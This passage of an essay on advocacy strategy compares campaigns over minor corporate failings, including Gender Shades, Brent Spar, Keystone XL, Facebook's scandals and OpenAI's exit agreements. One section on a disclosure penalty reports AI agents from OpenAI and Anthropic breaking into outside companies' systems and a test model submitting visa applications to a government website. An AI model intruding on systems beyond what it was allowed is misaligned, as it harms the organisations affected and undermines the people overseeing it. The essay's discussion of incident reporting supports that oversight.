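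| Kairos | No | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 points |

The named companies improved a great deal, mostly on the group the audit had shown they served worst. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is less informative than it looks because nobody had tested their products in 2017, so they could have improved since then from an even worse start. But the publicity had not brought them up to the level of the named companies, even though Kairos's founder had responded to the audit in public.

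This seems to conflict with Johnson's finding that unnamed competitors improved sharply. Employers near a publicised workplace had reason to fear that OSHA would inspect them next, whereas Amazon in early 2018 had less reason to expect two academics to test its product. An advocate who wants the whole industry to improve should probably name several labs and say when the next check will be.

Improvement on the published test did not always carry over to other problems. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on a related task, judging whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Many of the algorithms came from companies outside the audit, so the results show that the wider problem persisted,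 but not that the named companies had neglected the related task.

IBM's response also created a privacy problem. To make its software more accurate, the company collected a large set of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them. The audit had put pressure on IBM over accuracy, and the company treated privacy as expendable. IBM also reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up audit found 16.97 per cent. The company had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99 per cent confidence.

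The audit also helped campaigners make a broader case against police use of facial recognition. Shareholders and civil rights groups cited it when they asked companies to stop selling the technology to the police, and several American cities banned or restricted facial recognition. In June 2020 IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling to the police for the time being. The protests against racism that month were a more immediate cause than the two-year-old audit, but campaigners had a specific, well-documented failing to point to when public attention turned to the police. The narrow complaint probably helped the broader one because people could easily see that police might arrest someone the system had misidentified.

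### Which companies activists choose

How a company responds depends partly on why campaigners chose it. Michael Lenox and Charles Eesley (2009) studied environmental campaigns against American companies between 1988 and 2003 and found that activists tended to target large firms with heavy emissions. This seems a sensible use of limited resources, since those firms cause the most damage and can do the most to reduce it.

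Other research suggests that activists' choice of target is less closely tied to harm. Tim Bartley and Curtis Child (2014) studied the campaigns against sweatshops in the 1990s and found that a company's power, its place in the market and how easy it was to shame all helped to determine whether activists targeted it. A clothing company with a famous brand has more to lose from a scandal than an unknown supplier, even if conditions in their factories are the same.

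Brayden King and Mary-Hunter McDonnell found that companies with good reputations, and those that advertised their good works, were more likely to face boycotts. Activists have good reason to target them, because a company that has promised to behave well can be accused of hypocrisy, a charge that reporters like and the company's own staff may take seriously. Such a company may also give in sooner. But if many campaigners choose targets this way, companies have less reason to earn a good reputation, because having one attracts attacks.

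Human rights campaigns can focus attention on countries other than the worst abusers. According to Hafner-Burton, eleven countries had the worst possible score for political terror in 2000, but only three of them were among the ten that Amnesty International criticised most, which also included the United Kingdom and the United States. Amnesty's choices may have been reasonable, since British and American officials read its reports and other countries copy the two countries' behaviour. Abuses are also much easier to find out about in an open country than in North Korea.

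An AI lab that publishes detailed safety reports, invites outside testers and lets its staff speak gives critics far more material than one that publishes almost nothing. Critics could accuse Anthropic of weakening its scaling policy partly because it had published one. Advocates who choose the best-documented failing will therefore tend to criticise the most open labs, even if they don't mean to.

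### The disclosure penalty

A disclosure penalty is the harm a company suffers when critics attack it for a failing it disclosed, while companies that stay silent escape criticism. Suppose a lab's AI agent misbehaves, and reporting this would do 10 units of damage to the lab's reputation. If the lab says nothing, there is a one-in-five chance that somebody will find out, and the scandal would then do 30 units of damage. The average damage from silence is 6 units, so a lab that cares only about its reputation will keep quiet.

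Suppose a lab expects 10 units of harm from disclosing an incident and 6 from staying silent, given the chance of being found out, so it stays silent. If critics become twice as harsh about everything, the figures rise to 20 and 12, and the lab still stays silent. If they become twice as harsh only about concealment, the expected harm from disclosure remains 10 while the harm from silence rises to 12, so the lab reports the incident. Doubling the chance of discovery has the same effect. Criticism can therefore encourage or discourage disclosure, depending on how much of it targets concealment.

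Real labs have other reasons to disclose, including legal duties and employees who would object to a cover-up. This arithmetic also omits a lab's option of never searching its records for misbehaving agents, which would leave it with nothing to report or hide.

#### The reaction to Anthropic's reports

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic said it had found that some of its models had hacked into three companies. According to The Jerusalem Post, Democrats and some of President Trump's conservative supporters blamed his ties to the technology industry for the administration's limited response. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in demanding more information from the two companies. Both replied, but the press release *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands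 Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) said neither had been as open as the members had asked.

Anthropic then reported more incidents. On 8 October it told the State Department that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. A State Department official said that the department had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised any of the department's systems (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The next day Anthropic published a report that confirmed several incidents without naming the systems affected.

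The strongest reaction in October came from the White House, whose AI task force told all AI companies to report and remedy security incidents involving their models. The task force described this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but its statement included no penalties for companies that failed to comply.

Anthropic clearly received some bad publicity. Axios headlined its report on the new rule *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Engadget's headline, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026), at least made clear that the information came from the company. "Break into" is a strong term for filling in a public form, though it may fit some of the other incidents better.

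The summer's events look more like a penalty for disclosure than October's do. In their letter, members of Congress questioned the two companies that had come forward and made no such demand of companies that had reported nothing, though some of those may have had nothing to report. The members were also asking for more openness, which is different from punishing the companies for being open.

The White House rule counters the penalty for reporting, because it also requires labs that had stayed silent to report. Once every lab has to report incidents, a lab that does so stands out less, and one that conceals an incident has broken a rule as well as misled the public. But a rule without penalties for violations or independent checks does little to discourage silence, since it is hard to tell a lab that conceals incidents from one that has had none.

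Anthropic disclosed more in October despite congressional criticism in August and September, which suggests that moderate criticism doesn't silence a company that is inclined to report. The demand for information may even have encouraged the later report. But this is one company, and if another lab saw how Anthropic was treated and decided to keep quiet, the record wouldn't show it.

### Criticism that keeps the incentive to disclose

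Advocates can worry too much about penalising labs for disclosure. If a lab earns praise each time it admits that its agents entered somebody else's systems, admitting these intrusions can become an easy substitute for preventing them. The lab also chooses what to reveal and how to describe it, and could use a reputation for honesty to fend off regulation. On this argument, disclosure is useful only if somebody acts on it, so advocates who go easy on the most open labs waste the information.

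This argument for consequences is largely right, and Johnson's finding about unions supports it. But advocates can choose consequences that do not give labs more reason to stay silent. A lab that promptly reports an incident should face demands to fix the cause, and a lab that conceals the same incident should also face a penalty for concealing it.

In the case of the visa applications, an advocate could criticise Anthropic for letting a test model reach a live government website. That mistake would have been just as serious if a journalist had discovered it. The advocate could separately criticise the delay between the first application in May and Anthropic's report to the State Department in October. How harsh that criticism should be depends on when Anthropic found out. In the same statement, the advocate could ask every other lab whether it had searched its records for similar incidents,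 and later publish which labs had answered.

Ranking labs by how many incidents each has disclosed would put the most candid lab at the bottom and reward the one that had looked least for problems. Listing incidents that labs reported themselves separately from those that outsiders discovered would reduce this distortion. The ranking could also show how quickly each lab reported incidents and whether it let an outside investigator check its account.

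Gender Shades is another useful precedent. The researchers sent their results to the three companies they had audited in December 2017, about two months before the press named the companies. When they presented the study, they also reported IBM's improved results. The companies had time to respond but no power to stop publication, and a company that fixed the problem quickly could expect the researchers to say so. Because the audit named three competitors together, none could complain of being singled out.

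Advocates can also support measures that make it easier to discover what a lab conceals, such as independent audits and legal protection for staff who report problems. Contracts like OpenAI's exit agreements make discovery less likely, so a campaign against them could make other labs more willing to disclose serious incidents, even if the public never cares about employment law.

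## Case histories from environmental and technology campaigns

Johnson followed employers for a few years, and the Gender Shades researchers retested the software after fifteen months. A campaign about a minor failing may affect a larger issue much later, through a law, a network of activists, or a company that has learned to defend itself. Campaign histories cover these longer periods but rarely offer anything to compare the campaign with.

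### The Brent Spar

The Brent Spar was a 147-metre-tall floating oil tank that Shell installed in the North Sea in 1976. Shell no longer needed it once it had built a pipeline four years later. In February 1995 the British government approved Shell's plan to sink it in the deep Atlantic. Greenpeace's *Brent Spar* (2016) puts the cost of sinking it at £19 million and the cost of dismantling it on land at £41 million. Other European governments had 60 days to object, and none did.

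Greenpeace chose this target mainly for tactical reasons. It had campaigned against dumping at sea since the 1970s, and in 1993 governments had banned the dumping of radioactive waste. It now wanted them to extend the ban to oil installations, and the environment ministers of the North Sea countries were due to meet in Denmark in June 1995. According to *Media Agenda-Building Battles Between Greenpeace and Shell* (Bakir, 2001), Greenpeace decided to go ahead on 11 April, with a budget of £600,000 from its British, Dutch and German offices. Activists boarded the Spar on 30 April.

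The environmental damage that sinking the Brent Spar would do was not a major reason for Greenpeace's campaign against it. Huxham and Sumner (1999), in *Emotion, Science and Rationality*, interviewed three people from Greenpeace, two from Shell and three academic marine scientists. None of the eight considered the immediate environmental damage important, and one of the Greenpeace interviewees said it "was never the point". According to *Water and troubled oil* in Times Higher Education, Shell thought the Spar might contain about 20 millilitres of PCBs (a group of toxic chemicals), the same amount as in every 500 tonnes of mud at the mouth of the River Oder.

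Greenpeace was worried about the precedent that sinking the Brent Spar would set. According to Greenpeace's own history, Shell would eventually have to scrap about 400 other platforms. A Shell interviewee told Huxham and Sumner that the number likely to follow the Spar to the seabed was "more like 4 than 400". Four seems too low, because Shell had also argued that deep-sea disposal should remain possible for up to 50 installations in British waters. The British government was also about to relax its guidelines on dumping. Greenpeace had therefore picked a minor case whose outcome could decide a number of larger ones.

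#### How the campaign drew attention

Before the occupation, hardly anybody had heard of the Spar. Bakir cites a study of the Daily Telegraph, Daily Mail and Daily Mirror that found one article about it in each paper during the preceding months. Within seven weeks of the occupation, the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, had complained to the British prime minister at a G7 summit, and Shell's German company had received more than 11,000 letters.

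German drivers also boycotted Shell, but nobody seems to know how much this cost the company. The risk researcher Ragnar Löfstedt puts the fall in sales at 10 to 20 per cent, Bakir cites 30 to 50 per cent, and Greenpeace's history gives about 50 per cent. Advocates who cite the Spar as proof that boycotts work should probably use the lowest estimate. Some protesters fire-bombed two German petrol stations and shot at a third.

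On 20 June, Shell abandoned its plan to sink the Brent Spar. Löfstedt and Renn (1997) argue in *The Brent Spar Controversy* that the sinking would probably have gone unnoticed if Greenpeace and the media had not amplified it and if Shell and the government had not seemed untrustworthy.

#### The mistaken estimate

On 16 June, Greenpeace announced that the Spar might still contain more than 5,500 tonnes of oil, while Shell said there were about 100 tonnes of oily sludge. The activists had taken samples by lowering containers down vent pipes into the tanks. Schoon (1995) reported in *Greenpeace's Brent Spar apology* that they had not allowed for the length of the pipes, and that the containers had probably picked up oil trapped there. Greenpeace apologised to Shell in September. Reuters Events gives the final figure as about 10 tonnes of waste oil.

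Greenpeace's mistaken estimate cannot have done much to win the campaign, because Greenpeace published it only four days before Shell gave in, when the boycott had already begun and several governments had protested. The mistake damaged Greenpeace afterwards. The energy minister, Tim Eggar, said that journalists knew they had been "conned", and the political scientist Grant Jordan, quoted in Hacke (2023), thought Greenpeace had hurt its own image more than Shell's.

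The polling evidence of damage is less clear. In 1995, 71 per cent of the British public thought that Shell's plan was wrong. In a poll for Greenpeace the following January, only 23 per cent backed the group for stopping the sinking. The questions were different, and by then 43 per cent of people had not heard of the controversy, so the error may explain very little of the gap.

Greenpeace didn't need its estimate of what was in the Brent Spar's tanks, because its argument about precedent didn't depend on it. The estimate gave its opponents something they could prove wrong, and they used it to discredit the whole campaign. Shell's science had weaknesses too. In *Sound bites, science and the Brent Spar*, the deep-sea biologists Gage and Gordon (1995) doubted that one sinking would be a catastrophe, but they also criticised a report for Shell that wrongly described the deep sea as having relatively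 few species. An advocate who exaggerates a secondary failing can turn a debate in which both sides have made mistakes into one about the advocate's honesty.

#### Rules that lasted thirty years

In June 1995 most members of the OSPAR Commission, through which governments protect the north-east Atlantic, agreed to a moratorium on dumping offshore installations. Britain and Norway had reservations. A new British government dropped the country's objections in 1997, and a permanent ban followed in 1998.

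OSPAR (1998) prohibits dumping disused installations or leaving them in place. A government can make an exception for concrete structures and for the footings of the heaviest steel platforms if they were in place before February 1999. These exceptions cover some of the largest structures. According to OSPAR's *Special consultative meeting* (2019), members met in October 2019 to discuss Britain's plan to leave parts of four platforms in the Brent field. Greenpeace boarded platforms there again that year.

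The ban has nevertheless outlasted public interest by decades, which is the kind of survival Downs predicted. The UK Government's *Derogation methodology under OSPAR Decision 98/3, and associated policy changes* (2025) proposes a stricter procedure for exceptions, though few people outside the oil industry will have read it. A company would first have to show that it cannot reasonably remove the whole structure.

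Whether the campaign helped the larger issue depends on whether that issue is dumping at sea or oil and gas extraction, which Greenpeace also opposes. The campaign succeeded about as well as any campaign can on dumping, but there is little sign that it made a difference to extraction. Euronews' *UK gives green light to controversial North Sea gas project* (2026) reported that Britain approved another North Sea gas project in October 2026.

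#### Shell in Nigeria

In 1995 Greenpeace was also criticising Shell over something much worse in Nigeria. Oil production had polluted Ogoniland, home to about 500,000 people in the Niger Delta, and the military government was violently suppressing their protests. In November it executed the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other Ogoni activists.

The executions received heavy coverage, but Bakir found that British television news paid very little attention to the pollution during the two weeks around the sentences and executions. Greenpeace was campaigning on both human rights and the environment, and Bakir concludes that the two issues competed for airtime. Human rights got more coverage because it made better television and because Greenpeace's prominent allies emphasised it. This is a fairly direct example of one complaint about a company crowding out another in the news. The pollution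 was partly what the activists had died protesting about, so reporters may not cover both complaints even when they are closely connected.

Shell adopted a code of conduct that mentioned human rights but continued to invest in Nigeria. Bakir considers whether the Spar campaign had made matters worse by teaching Shell how quickly Greenpeace could mobilise people. Shell was better prepared by November, but it also had far more to lose by leaving Nigeria than by paying to dismantle one tank. Nigeria provided about 7 per cent of its profits from exploration and production. Better public relations may therefore have mattered less than what the demand would cost Shell. Similarly, an AI lab would lose far less by cancelling an exit contract than by slowing the development of its best models.

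### Ocean plastic

No single organisation chose ocean plastic as a target the way Greenpeace chose the Spar. Campaigners had worked on it for years before the BBC series *Blue Planet II* brought it to a huge British audience in late 2017. The issue was also easy to act on, because anyone could refuse a straw or carry a reusable bottle.

Governments responded quickly to the plastic items that people noticed. The European Union agreed in 2019 to ban several single-use plastic products, and England banned plastic straws, stirrers and cotton buds in 2020. Progress on limiting total plastic production was much slower. Negotiations on a United Nations treaty began in 2022, and a round meant to finish the treaty ended without agreement in August 2025.

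Stafford and Jones (2019) argue that the attention given to ocean plastic is a problem. They accept that plastic harms the sea, but consider climate change and overfishing more serious. They think plastic became a popular cause partly because it seems solvable with small lifestyle changes or technical fixes, such as machines that clean the ocean or biodegradable substitutes. In their view, this distracts people from the radical political and economic changes needed to reduce overconsumption, which causes both plastic pollution and the larger problems.

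In *There is nothing convenient about plastic pollution*, Avery-Gomm, Walker and colleagues (2019) replied that Stafford and Jones had given no evidence that work on plastic was holding back work on anything else. They also thought that the world had to deal with more than one environmental problem at a time, and that new problems should get additional resources.

The complaint about evidence is fair. Stafford and Jones gave a plausible reason why plastic might distract people, but they did not measure how many people it distracted. The point about resources is weaker. Perhaps new problems should attract new money, but campaigners have to plan for the money that exists. The groups in Boscarino's study could keep their older causes more easily because their income was growing.

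Stafford and Jones then narrowed their claim in *We should not separate out environmental issues*. They agreed with their critics that campaigners should not treat the issues separately, and now argued that the distraction came from the usual consumer and political approaches to plastic. They cited research on whether one environmentally friendly action leads to others, and public attitudes about threats to the Great Barrier Reef.

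The narrower claim is more convincing. It fits the experiments in which offering a green-energy default reduced support for a carbon tax, although research on people's own green habits mostly points the other way. The reef evidence is less useful because people who overrate plastic as a threat to coral might have underrated warming just as badly even if they had never heard of plastic.

Concern about plastic doesn't seem to have distracted people much from the two larger issues, climate change and overfishing. It peaked in Britain in 2018, and the school climate strikes and Extinction Rebellion began soon afterwards. In June 2019 Parliament made net-zero emissions by 2050 a legal target. Worry about plastic may have prepared people to worry about the climate, or climate protests may have succeeded in spite of it. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that the share of fish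 stocks being overfished has risen from about a tenth in 1974 to over a third, but most of that rise happened before ocean plastic became a popular cause, so concern about plastic can't have caused it.

*The fundamental links between climate change and marine plastic pollution* (Ford, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the argument over which problem matters more as unproductive. Plastic causes greenhouse gas emissions from production to disposal, and climate change worsens the storms and floods that spread it further. Ford and colleagues searched the scientific literature on the two problems in the ocean and found that only 0.4 per cent of the articles examined both. This shows that researchers study the problems separately, but not that one takes attention from the other. It also suggests that campaigners could have used the connection for years before many people did.

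The dispute gives AI safety advocates a useful way to compare demands about the same failing. If a group campaigning on data-centre water use asks for more efficient cooling, a lab can comply and build even more data centres. A public limit on how fast data centres expand would also affect how much computing power labs have for training. The limit is harder to win, and it would be dishonest to demand it in the name of water if the group's real concern is loss of control, though a group that cares about both can say so.

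### Keystone XL

In 2008 the Canadian company TransCanada applied to build Keystone XL, a pipeline that would carry up to 830,000 barrels of oil a day from Alberta to Nebraska. Most of the oil would come from oil sands, and extracting it takes a lot of energy. For several years the pipeline mainly concerned landowners, Native American groups and others along the route.

National climate groups took up the campaign against the Keystone XL pipeline in 2011, in large part because the US Senate had abandoned a bill to cap carbon emissions the previous summer and there was little chance that Congress would pass another. The pipeline would cross an international border, so it needed a permit from the executive branch, and President Obama could refuse one without asking Congress. The climate scientist James Hansen had also warned that fully exploiting the oil sands would mean "game over" for the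 climate.

The writer Bill McKibben and his group 350.org helped organise two weeks of sit-ins against the Keystone XL pipeline outside the White House in August 2011, and police arrested more than 1,200 people. Tens of thousands rallied in Washington in February 2013. The State Department had approved two other pipelines for oil-sands crude, in 2008 and 2009, with far less public attention.

#### Was it a poor target?

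Critics who also wanted to cut emissions thought the movement had chosen the wrong target in the Keystone XL pipeline. Jonathan Chait argued in New York magazine in 2013 that environmentalists should have concentrated on federal rules for existing power plants, which could reduce emissions far more. These critics also pointed out that oil companies could use trains or other pipelines if Obama refused the permit.

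The State Department's 2014 review mostly supported them. It concluded that approving or rejecting any one pipeline was unlikely to change the rate of oil-sands extraction much. It estimated that the oil carried by Keystone XL would add between 1.3 and 27.4 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year compared with the oil it would replace. The higher figure was about half of one per cent of the carbon dioxide the United States emitted from energy at the time, which was about 5,400 million tonnes a year.

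Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute thought the State Department had left out an important effect on oil prices. If the pipeline increased the supply of oil, the world price would fall slightly and people would burn more. Allowing for this, they estimated that the pipeline could add as much as 110 million tonnes a year to emissions, or about 2 per cent of American energy emissions. This was the top of their range, and it depended on the pipeline increasing extraction, which was the point in dispute. The State Department itself accepted that transport costs could restrict extraction if oil became cheap enough, and oil prices fell by about half later that year.

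Companies did find other ways to move oil. In 2014 the State Department allowed Enbridge, a competitor of TransCanada, to send more oil across the border by switching it between two existing pipelines. Oil-sands production roughly doubled between 2011 and the early 2020s. It might have grown faster without the campaign, but that difference is much smaller than "game over" implied.

#### The case for a visible decision

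The campaign's defenders replied that the critics were judging a protest as if it were a climate policy. David Roberts, then at the environmental magazine Grist, argued that a movement needs fights that arouse strong feelings, and that activists cannot simply transfer their energy to whichever policy an analyst thinks most efficient. Few people would risk arrest over the details of a power-plant rule, but Keystone XL had a route people could see on a map and a company to oppose, and the president had to approve or reject it.

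This reply is persuasive about opportunity cost, since many of the people outside the White House would not otherwise have spent the week writing comments on power-plant regulations. There is also little sign that the pipeline campaign displaced work on the regulations. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed its power-plant rule in 2014, during the Keystone fight, and received more than four million public comments. But the rule fared worse than the protest, because the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016 and it never took effect. Critics could not have known this in 2013, but the expected benefit of a better target depends partly on the chance of losing.

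Whether the Keystone XL campaign built a movement is harder to establish. 350.org later promoted fossil fuel divestment and helped organise a 2014 march in New York that drew hundreds of thousands of people. Activists used similar tactics against the Dakota Access pipeline in 2016. The same people and organisations appear repeatedly, which is decent evidence that the Keystone XL campaign trained and connected activists. But they might have kept organising even if Obama had approved the pipeline in 2011, because the defeat might have angered them.

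The campaign had less effect on the general public. In March 2015, 32 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they worried a great deal about global warming, only four points more than in 2010. Pew Research Center polls in 2013 and 2014 found that most Americans supported the pipeline. Obama rejected the pipeline anyway in November 2015, saying that it had played an "overinflated role" in political debate but that approving it would undercut American leadership on climate change. By then the protests had made the permit a symbol, so refusing it was useful to him a few weeks before the Paris climate summit.

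A president can reverse a predecessor's decision. Donald Trump approved the pipeline in 2017, opponents delayed it in court, and Joe Biden revoked the permit on his first day in office in 2021. The company, by then called TC Energy, abandoned the project that June. The campaign kept the pipeline from operating for a decade but, unlike Greenpeace's campaign against the Spar, produced no general rule against similar projects.

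Safety advocates face a similar choice when a lab plans a particular model release or data centre. A campaign against one visible decision can attract people who would never read a policy paper. Advocates should estimate how much danger stopping the project would prevent, without treating the campaign's popularity as evidence. They should also decide beforehand what general rule to ask for if they win.

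### Facebook's two scandals

Facebook is a closer comparison to AI labs because it is a technology company whose internal workings are hard for outsiders to examine. In its two largest scandals, whistleblowers and journalists decided what became public, and campaigners had to work with the story the press and legislators made of it.

#### Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 The New York Times and The Observer reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Their main source was Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the consultancy. The data came from a personality quiz app by the researcher Aleksandr Kogan. About 270,000 people had installed it, but Facebook's rules at the time also let an app collect information about its users' friends. Facebook later estimated that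 up to 87 million people were affected.

The Guardian had already reported in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica was using Facebook data for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign, but little happened. By 2018, Trump had won, Britain had voted to leave the European Union, and a whistleblower could describe the company from the inside. The same failing had become part of an explanation for events that millions of people were still trying to understand.

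The best-documented failing was Facebook's permissiveness. It had let thousands of other developers collect data in a similar way, and had not properly checked that Cambridge Analytica had deleted the data it obtained. Much of the coverage focused instead on the claim that psychological profiles had allowed Cambridge Analytica to manipulate voters, which turned out to be the weakest part of the story. Britain's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that the company's methods mostly relied on widely available techniques, and found no significant involvement by the company in the Brexit referendum.

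The exaggerated claims about Cambridge Analytica probably helped the cause of privacy at first. Legislators questioned Mark Zuckerberg for two days in April 2018, and in 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order. California passed a strong privacy law in June 2018. Campaigners there had already been collecting signatures for a privacy ballot measure, and Facebook stopped funding the opposition to that measure after the scandal. But Congress passed no general privacy law in the following years, and Facebook's number of daily users kept growing.

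Facebook's remedy also hindered research, and this harm received much less attention. In 2018 the company sharply restricted the tools through which outside software could collect data. This protected users, but academics had relied on the same tools to study misinformation and political advertising. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political adverts, citing its privacy obligations under a Federal Trade Commission order. An official at the commission replied that the order did not prevent research of this kind.

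After Gender Shades, IBM sacrificed privacy to improve accuracy. Facebook similarly sacrificed outside scrutiny to improve privacy, or used privacy as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. A lab could respond to a scandal about leaked chatbot conversations by refusing outside safety researchers access in the name of security. Advocates who publicise such a leak should include protected research access in their demands.

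#### Frances Haugen's documents

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to The Wall Street Journal, Congress and US financial regulators. The Journal began publishing articles about them in September 2021. The documents covered a wide range of failings, and American politicians responded much more strongly to some than to others.

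| What the documents described | What followed in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies | A Senate hearing on protecting children; a pause in plans for a children's Instagram; a child safety bill that the Senate passed in 2024; lawsuits by more than 40 states |
| A 2018 change to the news feed rewarded posts that provoked anger | Several bills on how platforms rank posts, none of which Congress passed in that session |
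| Facebook moderated posts poorly in Ethiopia and other countries at risk of violence | Questions at hearings, but no law |
| Facebook exempted prominent users from some of its rules | A review by Facebook's own Oversight Board |

Frances Haugen told the Senate that the violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia was only the beginning of something more terrifying, and she repeatedly identified Facebook's ranking of posts by engagement as the underlying problem. But the hearing was called "Protecting Kids Online", and senators from both parties could agree about children but not about misinformation or free speech.

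The research on teenagers was also less conclusive than much of the coverage implied. The best-known finding was that 32 per cent of girls *who already felt bad about their bodies* said Instagram made them feel worse. Because this figure relied on self-reports, it could not establish that Instagram was the cause. Facebook pointed out that on most of the other problems in the survey, more girls said Instagram helped than said it harmed them. The story probably spread because parents could connect it with their own children, as Hilgartner and Bosk would have expected.

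Concern about teenagers may still have helped the wider issue. It brought the documents to people who would never have read about ranking systems, and some of the child safety bills would have restricted features that keep users scrolling. It may also have affected AI labs, since the states' suits against OpenAI are modeled on a case against Meta, Facebook's parent company. But a senator who had voted for a child safety bill could tell voters that something had been done about Facebook. People in Ethiopia don't elect US senators, and it is hard to see how publicity about teenagers helped them.

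European legislators acted on more of what Haugen disclosed. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and Haugen spoke to the European Parliament while it was considering the bill. The final law requires the largest platforms to assess risks from their ranking systems and to give approved researchers access to data. Most of this was already in the proposal, so Haugen deserves only part of the credit. But her documents were far more useful to legislators already working on a bill than to senators who had to start a new one.

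Facebook had commissioned the research that Haugen leaked, so the scandal may have punished the company for studying its own harms. In 2025 current and former employees told Congress that, after the leak, Meta's lawyers had discouraged or altered internal research on sensitive subjects, including children's safety. Meta denied suppressing research. If the employees are right, some of the evidence that a later whistleblower could have revealed does not exist. AI labs also study the harm their own models might do, and a campaign that condemns a lab for doing such a study gives labs a reason to stop.

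### What four famous cases can establish

A few well-documented examples can refute a general rule. A campaign against the nearly harmless sinking of one oil platform produced a ban on dumping them that has lasted for decades, so it is hard to maintain that publicity for a minor failing always wastes attention. Facebook's restrictions on researchers show that a company can respond to one complaint in a way that makes other failings harder to detect.

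An advocate cannot use these cases to estimate how often either outcome occurs. All four are famous, and people remember the Spar because it was so unusual. For every occupation that stopped a multinational company, there may have been dozens that got minor local coverage and changed nothing. The two pipelines that the State Department approved before Keystone XL would belong in that larger group, as would the Guardian's 2015 Cambridge Analytica story if nobody had returned to it.

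These histories also can't measure crowding out very well. Nobody knows how much coverage overfishing would have received in 2018 without the attention to plastic, or what climate activists would have done in 2011 without a pipeline to oppose. The competition between pollution and human rights in coverage of Ogoniland is easier to see because Bakir examined a short period in which one organisation was promoting both. Even there, the pollution might have received no more airtime if Saro-Wiwa had lived.

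Attention tended to produce rules where officials already had a relevant decision to make, a pattern that may be worth testing. The North Sea ministers had a meeting scheduled, California had a ballot measure on privacy, and the European Parliament had a bill on digital platforms. Keystone XL also depended on a pending decision, though a permit affects only one project. An obvious explanation is that a burst of attention may last only weeks, while a new law takes much longer to prepare.

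But it is easy to find a pattern in four cases after learning how they ended, and almost any large company has some official decision pending somewhere. A better test would take every campaign Greenpeace started in, say, the 1990s, record which ones had a decision pending without looking at the results, and then compare how often campaigns with and without a pending decision led to a rule. Until someone does this, an advocate might reasonably use a pending decision to choose between two otherwise similar failings, but not to justify choosing a trivial failing over a serious one.

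## Campaigns over particular failings at AI labs

Critics have run enough campaigns against AI labs since 2024 to allow some comparison, although none is old enough to show whether its results will last as long as the ban that followed the Brent Spar campaign. The demands differ greatly in how much they require of a lab. OpenAI could cancel its exit contracts with an email, but a lab can satisfy a town that opposes a data centre only by building it elsewhere or not building it at all.

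### Exit agreements

Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on 17 May 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements included a lifelong ban on criticism. According to a passage from the article reproduced in Willison (2024), employees who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused to sign anyway. He said he expected to lose equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

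Sam Altman said the next day that he had not known about the threat to equity (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). On 22 May Piper reported that Altman's signature was on corporate documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. A day later, according to Bloomberg, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Some outsiders doubted that the release was as broad as OpenAI claimed, because few people had reported receiving one, but Piper was confident that it was.

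The episode took six days, partly because the demand was easy to meet. OpenAI also had to think about its current staff, who owned the same kind of equity and could see what might happen to them when they left. This fits Johnson's finding that publicity about workplace safety had the most effect where workers could pressure their employers.

Anthropic had similar terms in some of its severance agreements. It said nothing publicly about them until July 2024, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, wrote that he knew of them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had recently been removing the terms and would not enforce them. He also said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that some earlier agreements had been unclear about this. Habryka called that last claim a lie. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, said his agreement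 had explicitly barred him from mentioning it, though Anthropic had since released him.

If McCandlish was right about the timing, the row over OpenAI probably prompted Anthropic to look at its own contracts. But former employees who thought they were still bound by them learned of the change only because an outsider raised the issue. Publicity about one lab may lead another to review its own practices without telling anyone.

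#### What the former staff did next

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published a letter with demands that went well beyond ending one contract. They asked every lab to stop banning criticism, to let staff report dangers anonymously to boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. In September one of them, William Saunders, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI might build AI as capable as humans within a few years and that nobody knew how to make such systems safe. Kokotajlo later led the team behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which humans lose control of AI. US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

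Attention moved from a secondary failing to the higher-stakes issue more clearly here than in any other AI campaign. The case is weaker evidence about the contracts themselves, because Kokotajlo had never signed one and could have spoken anyway. The publicity may have helped him mainly by making him known for giving up a fortune to stay free to talk.

Part of what the letter asked for is now law in California. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, prohibits contracts that stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage those dangers, so an engineer on another team may not be protected. It also protects only reports about danger, whereas OpenAI's agreements had banned all criticism.

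Piper's first article competed for attention with other stories about OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as joint head of the company's team for controlling future systems, published his warning about its safety culture on the same day. Three days later the actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her voice. Leike's post still drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg, and each story gave reporters a reason to mention the others. Nobody seems to have estimated what the coverage would have been like if the contracts had stayed secret.

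### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

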